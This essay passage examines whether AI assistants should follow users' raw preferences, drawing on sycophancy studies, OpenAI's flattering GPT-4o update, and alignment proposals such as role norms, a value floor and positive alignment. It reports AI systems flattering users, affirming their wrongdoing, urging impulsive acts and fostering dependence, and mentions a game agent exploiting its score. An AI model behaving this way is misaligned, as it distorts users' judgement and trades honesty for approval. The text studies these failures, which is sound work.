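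The models explain why AI systems might change what people want, but they don't show whether they do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for warning signs in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers used other versions of Claude to rate the conversations, and over 95% of the ratings in a validation set were within one severity level of a human's.

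By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. In their example of a distorted value judgement, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. She knows the facts and thinks the forest matters, but the conversation pressures her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Her judgement would also be distorted if she began with the economic view and the assistant pressured her into protecting the forest.

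Because transcripts rarely reveal someone's deeper values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they looked at how far users handed their moral decisions over to Claude. They rated the potential as moderate if users regularly asked Claude to decide what was right, and as severe if they relied on it systematically, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance. In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and the users accepted this without reasoning about it themselves.

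Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for her. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but none of distorted value judgements. Their method would miss anyone whose values changed without her noticing, or who later regretted the change and never told Claude.

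The standard deliberately avoids relying on a theory of the good. Sharma and colleagues reject training assistants to embody predetermined "good" values, and hold that people have to discover their own. But suppose that Vasanti, whose husband beat her, had kept asking an assistant whether he was abusive, and had accepted its answer that he was. By this standard, the conversation would have had the potential to distort her values, even though the answer was right. Sharma and colleagues could reply that potential isn't actual distortion, and that she might have reached the same view by her own values, but researchers who see only the transcript can't tell whether she would have.

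They made one exception to neutrality. Before rating the conversations, they filtered out those in which users showed malicious intent, because they thought an assistant shouldn't empower people to do harm. That is a moral judgement, but it doesn't require a theory of the good.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained on these ratings alone might therefore encourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that this could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. If so, some of these users may have been acting on their own values when they asked Claude to decide.

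### Flattery and the feeling of being right

Experiments can show more directly what flattery does to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 AI models affirmed users' actions, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

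They then ran three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four such posts, and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. This table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies, compared with the critical ones, on seven-point scales:

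| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The style of the reply made no significant difference to these results, and neither did telling participants that a person had written it. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the experiments, reports that participants who talked to the flattering model in the live chat rated the answers they received 9% higher in quality, and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher, than those who talked to the critical model did. Participants also trusted the flattering model more, and some described it as "objective"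 or "fair".

In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. No participants talked to a neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people feel guilty rather than the flattering model making them feel innocent. The experiments measured people's judgements and intentions only immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effects last or whether flattery makes people want more flattery than before.

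For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues treated participants' judgement as distorted because it moved away from what most people on the forum thought. This standard requires moral opinions about particular quarrels, but no general account of a good life. They had weaker grounds for calling judgement distorted in the live chats, because no forum had judged those conflicts. Participants who became more confident that they were right, or less willing to apologise, may have been justified.

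A better standard is what people want from advice. Cheng and colleagues point out that we usually ask for advice to get an outside view that can correct our own biases. If a participant wanted such a view and wrongly thought the flattering model was providing it, her trust in the model rested on a false belief. We can then fault her preference for the model without deciding who was right in the quarrel. This doesn't apply to someone who only wanted comfort and knew she was getting it.

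### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback helped produce a flattering assistant. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Besides flattering people, the new version fuelled their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

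The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A few days before the longer account, the company said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

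Before the release, OpenAI had let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI judged the failure by its own published principles for model behaviour, which discourage flattery.

The testers resemble Hume's qualified judges, since they had practised, had compared many models, and noticed something the measurements didn't show. They didn't need a theory of the good to notice it. But OpenAI needed a reason to overrule users who liked the new version. One such reason would be that some users falsely believed the praise was an honest opinion, which requires no judgement about what is good for people. OpenAI also worried about users' mental health and emotional over-reliance, and these concerns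 require a few particular judgements about what is bad for people.

Researchers already knew that human feedback could have this effect. A 2023 study led by Mrinank Sharma had documented flattery in language models. A year before the GPT-4o update, Carroll and colleagues cited it as an expected result of having people rate answers that can influence their ratings. There is also older evidence that software can affect people without giving them arguments. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts. The experiment did not measure whether their values changed.

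### The user who likes being flattered

The studies show that flattery affects people's judgement and that people tend to reward it. They don't show that training on ratings leads an assistant to create a lasting taste for praise in its users. In the last of the six cases, we assume that this has happened, and our verdict on the user depends on what else is true of him.

A user's preference for a flattering assistant is defective by Hume's test if he thinks the praise is accurate, and by Williams's if he still hopes to write well. The difficult case is a user who has lost that ambition. He knows the assistant flatters him, wants nothing that honest criticism would give him, and is pleased with how things have turned out. His preference passes every test based only on his present attitudes.

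We can still consult the attitudes he had before he used the assistant. They can't be a permanent standard, or he could never outgrow his childhood tastes. But they may have included preferences about how his preferences should change. He might have been happy for good books to change his taste, but appalled by the idea that software would praise him until he stopped caring about his work. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences of this kind.

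If he would have objected to the process in advance, that gives us a reason to criticise what the assistant did to him, without relying on a theory of the good. It gives us a weaker reason to discount what he wants now, as in the case of the brainwashed Beth. He may also have been narrow-minded about the process beforehand. For example, someone raised in the sect that teaches obedience might object in advance to any process that could lead him to doubt, including an honest conversation.

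We could also let him use an honest assistant for a month. If he then preferred it, we would have evidence that his taste for flattery depended on having nothing better to compare it with. But a month of honest criticism might also change what he wants, so the trial is not a neutral measurement. If he goes back to the flattering assistant, an Aristotelian can still call his preference defective, but only by claiming that he should care how good his work is.

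## What could replace raw preferences as a target for AI

If flattery changes how people rate an assistant, developers who don't want to train on those ratings need another target. They could aim at what a better-informed user would want, or at what is good for the user. They could also write rules for how an assistant should behave. For example, they could write a rule against praising bad work without settling whether anything is wrong with wanting praise.

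### From instructions to values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things a system could align with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if informed and rational, her interests, and values. He uses "values" to mean what an individual or society believes the system morally ought to do.

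Instructions fail because people can't spell out everything they mean. In the game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that understood intentions would avoid that mistake, but it would still fetch the polluted water that the man at the river intends to drink.

Gabriel rejects revealed preferences as a target, partly because they can reflect ignorance, addiction or adaptation to deprivation, and partly because people have preferences about how others should live. He doesn't think informed preferences are enough either because, as Hume held, a fully informed person can still want to harm himself.

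Some philosophers reply that reason also selects ends. According to Gabriel, they think it is irrational to devote one's life to counting grass "to the detriment of relationships, physical health, and well-being". He doesn't build on this view because its supporters disagree about which ends reason requires. He thinks people disagree less about interests, since most accept that health, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and self-worth are part of well-being.

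People can agree on such a list and still disagree about Asha, who eats less than her husband and prefers it that way. An assistant with food on its list can detect that she is going hungry. It also needs a way to weigh food against peace at home before it can advise her to insist on an equal share and risk a quarrel.

Gabriel prefers values as the target, partly because a person's interests don't settle what a system may do for her at other people's expense. Stealing, for example, might be in her interest. A target based on values can combine several of the other targets, for instance by following her directions unless that would harm someone else. But somebody has to choose the values. Developers could try to avoid the choice by training a system to imitate a morally good person, much as robots learn a task by imitating an expert. Gabriel points out that they would first have to identify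 such a person, and Aristotle's use of the good person as a measure has the same difficulty. He concludes that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for people who disagree, and that this doesn't require finding the true moral theory.

### Preferences made from reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI researchers can't explain which preferences are acceptable while they treat preferences as basic, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

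1. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her.
2. She tries to weigh these evaluations against one another, and may only partly succeed.
3. She acts on whatever ranking results.

In one of their examples, someone can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she can't weigh freedom against security, she has no preference between the countries, but she isn't indifferent either, since a small improvement to one of them might not settle the matter. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each country a number, and one number must be higher unless they are equal. An assistant that relied on such a function might steer her towards one country before she had made up her mind.

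The three-stage model also provides a way to criticise a preference. Suppose Nadia wants help with a weak plot and rates a reply as helpful because it praised her. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, judging whether something is helpful involves estimating what the person was trying to do and whether it helped her do it. The praise didn't help Nadia fix her plot, so she has misapplied her own concept of helpfulness. This criticism doesn't require a theory of the good, even on the strict reading, because it depends only on her goal and the facts.

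Philosophers call "helpful" a thick concept because it describes something as well as evaluating it, whereas "preferable" is thin because it reveals almost nothing about the thing preferred. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those centrally concerned with values. They favoured heavily cited papers, so their finding describes the influential research of those years better than it describes current practice.

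In 2025, Joe Edelman and co-authors proposed "thick" models of value as an alternative to raw preferences. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), these models represent practices, roles and institutional norms, and developers would use them to align organisations as well as AI systems. For example, such a model might record that Nadia belongs to a writers' group that prizes candour, and an assistant could then interpret her request for comments as a request for frank ones.

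However, thick concepts can support preferences that many people would criticise. "Dutiful" is as thick as "helpful", and Asha's mother might use it to praise her for eating less. A thick model could accurately explain how Asha's preference follows from values she shares with her neighbours, but an assistant would still need another basis for deciding whether to act on that preference.

### Norms for an assistant

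Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who rate answers are usually asked how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, not which answer they would like for themselves. Their ratings are therefore evidence about the standard the system is really meant to meet.

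On their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It may give her values priority over her immediate requests. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it refuses to harm other people for her. Such an assistant could remind Parfit's addict that he wants to be rid of his craving, and it wouldn't secretly give anyone Arneson's pill.

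This ideal requires judgements about which influences on a person are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. They want the people a system affects to agree on its norms, but they don't think everyone should simply have an equal vote. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, averaging their judgements will produce a system that also fails to detect it, so developers might give more weight to the people it harms. Similarly, most users might enjoy an assistant that writes copyrighted stories on request, but the copyright holders could have a veto.

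This approach appeals to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely because it needs no universal account of which outcomes are better. They expect people to agree more easily on rules for an assistant than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This seems plausible, since a Catholic and an atheist who disagree about how to live may both want an assistant that doesn't lie to them.

### A floor that no majority can lower

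Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that if the people negotiating have bad values, a fair procedure may endorse those values. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable, and UNICEF's estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be raised properly. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. For example, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but someone who hates this practice could truthfully say the same.

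Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they favour a demanding kind of agreement, in which a system's standards must be justifiable to each person affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A child could surely reject a norm that lets adults hit him. But this test depends on what counts as reasonable. Asha doesn't reject the norm that wives eat less, and to say that she could reasonably reject it, we need a standard of fair treatment that she may not share. That standard belongs to a theory of justice rather than a theory of the good, but it can't come from the agreement itself.

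Kazeev and Phan would instead set a floor that applies whatever people prefer. Its four parts are competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they suggest ways to test each one without asking whether users approve:

| Part of the floor | What it requires of the system | How developers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Solving the user's actual problem | By results, such as whether a business plan leads to a viable business |
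| Accuracy | Getting facts right | By forecasting scores and by whether its confidence matches how often it is right |
| Honesty | Not asserting what it represents as false, or misleading people to win approval | By whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities when a question is reworded |
| Lawfulness | Not helping with fraud, bribery or other abuses of power | Against measures of how predictably and evenly institutions apply rules |

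Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how the system may pursue it. The system may not assert a false claim, however much the claim would please or benefit the user. For example, it can write a persuasive sales pitch, but it can't invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond these minimum standards, Kazeev and Phan want systems to adapt to different views on matters such as how much people owe their families.

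The limit on deception matters because a system that developers judge only by results might learn to tell useful lies. For example, patients may follow a treatment more closely if someone exaggerates its benefits. Kazeev and Phan call flattery and paternalism mirror images because both involve deceiving people, the flatterer to win their approval and the paternalist to get good results.

### Does the floor contain a theory of the good?

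Kazeev and Phan think the floor doesn't depend on a theory of the good. They claim only an "objectivity of means, not of ends", and compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods, which are things people have reason to want whatever else they want. Accurate information, for example, is useful both to a monk and to someone devoted to counting blades of grass. They also argue that each part of the floor has an external benchmark, whereas views about gender roles, for instance, have none.

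The argument about means can't support a ban on lying when a lie would help someone reach her goal, which is when the ban matters most. Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that flattering illusions about oneself sustain motivation and well-being. If a runner will finish her marathon training only when her assistant exaggerates her progress, the lie is a good means to her goal. The ban has to rest on something other than means, such as her right not to be deceived. That is a moral claim about how to treat her, and it doesn't require a theory of what makes her life go well.

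The argument about benchmarks shows that developers can measure accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy matters more than comfort. A nurse can measure whether Asha is underweight, so if being measurable were enough to put accuracy on the floor, health would belong there too.

The floor is also too limited for some of the cases Kazeev and Phan use to support it. They report that parents in more than 130 jurisdictions may legally use corporal punishment at home. An assistant there could truthfully tell a father how corporal punishment harms children and then help him punish his son within the law, without breaking any of the four requirements. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on harmful but lawful requests would remain, but those limits depend on the judgement that hurting a child is bad for him, which is the kind of particular value judgement the piecemeal reading allows.

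Kazeev and Phan assume more about the good in defending the floor than the floor itself does. They argue that ordinary preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, whose signs include extreme inequality, corruption, distrust and declining happiness. A developer can apply the four requirements without a theory of the good, but needs at least part of an account of what makes a society go well to accept Kazeev and Phan's reasons for imposing them.

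### Starting from flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose "positive alignment", which means developing AI systems that are safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. A system could meet every safety rule and still do its users little good. They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness until "positive psychology" began to study what makes lives go well.

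Training AI systems to support flourishing might prevent faults such as flattery better than forbidding each fault separately. This proposal is tentative and draws on findings that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. Those findings are about human patients, so they are weak evidence about how a language model will respond to training.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to consider pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and the development of human capacities, rather than rely on a single theory of well-being. They expect these four to support one another. Someone who becomes more patient, for example, may achieve more of her goals and be happier for it. But the theories conflict over a man who spends his life counting blades of grass, because he enjoys himself and gets what he wants while neglecting most objective goods. A system that considers all four can't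 judge how well his life is going until someone decides how much weight to give each.

They answer that users and communities should decide for themselves what a system promotes. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, while others may authorise one to help them live up to their long-term aims, as a client relies on a lawyer's advice but keeps the final decision. This suits the addict, who can ask his assistant to help him stay away from the drug. In effect, the proposal applies Frankfurt's standard with the person's consent, so it too misses the contented woman and the person who took the pill, because neither will ask for help. Despite its name, it relies mainly on what people choose and much less on a theory of the good.

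### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their systems

Two leading developers have published documents on how their systems should behave, and both documents combine several of these targets. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". They should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, but should try to understand users' goals, clarify assumptions, and give critical feedback when appropriate.

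Under this guidance, the assistant mostly applies the user's own standard. Clarifying assumptions would help the man at the river, and understanding goals would help a writer who enjoys praise but still wants to write well. If the user no longer cares about his writing, the assistant would need another reason to criticize it. Other principles in the same document set standards of accuracy and balance users' autonomy against precautions to prevent harm or abuse.

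According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's constitution for Claude offers ways to weigh helpfulness against other values and discusses how to help Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and their users. Anthropic may also issue guidelines on matters such as medical advice. Claude should give these priority over more general forms of helpfulness, although they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Claude might therefore follow a medical guideline over a patient's wish, much as a doctor might follow a hospital's protocol. The guideline is a norm for Claude's role, so Claude could follow it without judging the patient's preference defective.

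Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* also uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude, partly because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. This resembles McDowell's view that no set of rules fully captures a good person's judgement. A wise adviser may notice that a request defeats its own purpose even if no rule covers it. But users have to rely on their own judgement to check whether the advice is wise, as people do with Aristotle's good person. Anthropic warns that Claude won't always live up to the document, so the document is better evidence of Anthropic's aims than of how Claude behaves.

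### The proposals and the six cases

The table shows whether each target would give an assistant a reason not to take a preference at face value. The entries are inferred from how the proposals define their targets, not from tests. The table leaves out instructions and revealed preferences, since an assistant with either target would generally take all six preferences at face value.

| Case | Informed preferences | Interests | Role norms | The floor | Flourishing as the user defines it |
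|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man at the polluted river | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grass-counter | No | If he neglects other goods | No | No | If he wants to change |
| Addict | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, because of his own wish | If his goal is to quit | If he asks for help |
| Contented woman | If learning more would change her mind | Yes | If the agreed norms protect her | No | If she asks for help |
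| Person who took the pill | No | Depends on what he lost | No, but an assistant may not give it to him secretly | No, but an assistant may not give it to him secretly | No |
| User who prefers flattery | If he thinks the praise is honest | Depends on what he loses by it | If it conflicts with his values | No, but an assistant may not give him false praise | If he wants to improve |
| **What the target assumes about the good** | Nothing, if only facts count | A list of goods and their relative importance | Which influences are acceptable | Little in the tests, more in their defence | Mostly what the user chooses |

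Role norms and the floor deal with the pill and false praise by restricting the assistant, without finding fault with the person. This may be enough for a developer, because the developer is responsible for what the assistant does. But it doesn't help with a preference that existed before the assistant did. Of the five targets, only a person's interests give an assistant clear grounds to question the contented woman's preference whatever she or her community thinks, and that target also assumes the most about the good.

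### Paternalism, disagreement and the power of developers

An assistant that acts on a person's interests may treat an adult like a child. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that guidance isn't paternalistic if the person has authorised it and can withdraw. If the person hasn't authorised it, an assistant can still question a preference without overruling it. It could tell Asha that her weakness probably comes from eating too little, and then help her with whatever she decides. This respects her choice, but it may leave her hungry. It also isn't entirely neutral, because the assistant has to decide which facts to mention unasked, and it would mention this one because it treats health as important.

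People also disagree about what is good, so any target beyond their preferences may impose one group's values on another. Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that even their floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. They agree that choosing it reflects a tradition, but point out that developers have already accepted such standards in practice. For contested questions above the floor, they want an assistant to present the range of reasonable views. That works well when someone asks for advice, but not when the assistant has to act. If Asha's family lets an assistant plan its meals, the assistant has to decide how much food she gets.

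The objection about power is harder to answer. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems each month, so a few companies that write norms for their assistants can influence a large part of humanity. Returning to raw preferences wouldn't remove this power, because developers would still choose whom to ask, what to ask them, and when. Kazeev and Phan say that a system "aligned" with people's preferences is really aligned with whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the budget for raters. They propose that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons, so that others can challenge it. Publication doesn't oblige a company to change anything, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want democratic bodies with real authority over AI systems.

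Another way to limit the power of developers is to have many assistants, aligned with different norms, and let people choose among them. Laukkonen and colleagues favour many centres of oversight and want communities to be able to adapt systems to their own values. The easier it is to switch assistants, the more easily people can escape one company's idea of a good life, but users who prefer flattery can also escape honest criticism more easily. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that people will abandon an assistant that scolds them for one that doesn't.
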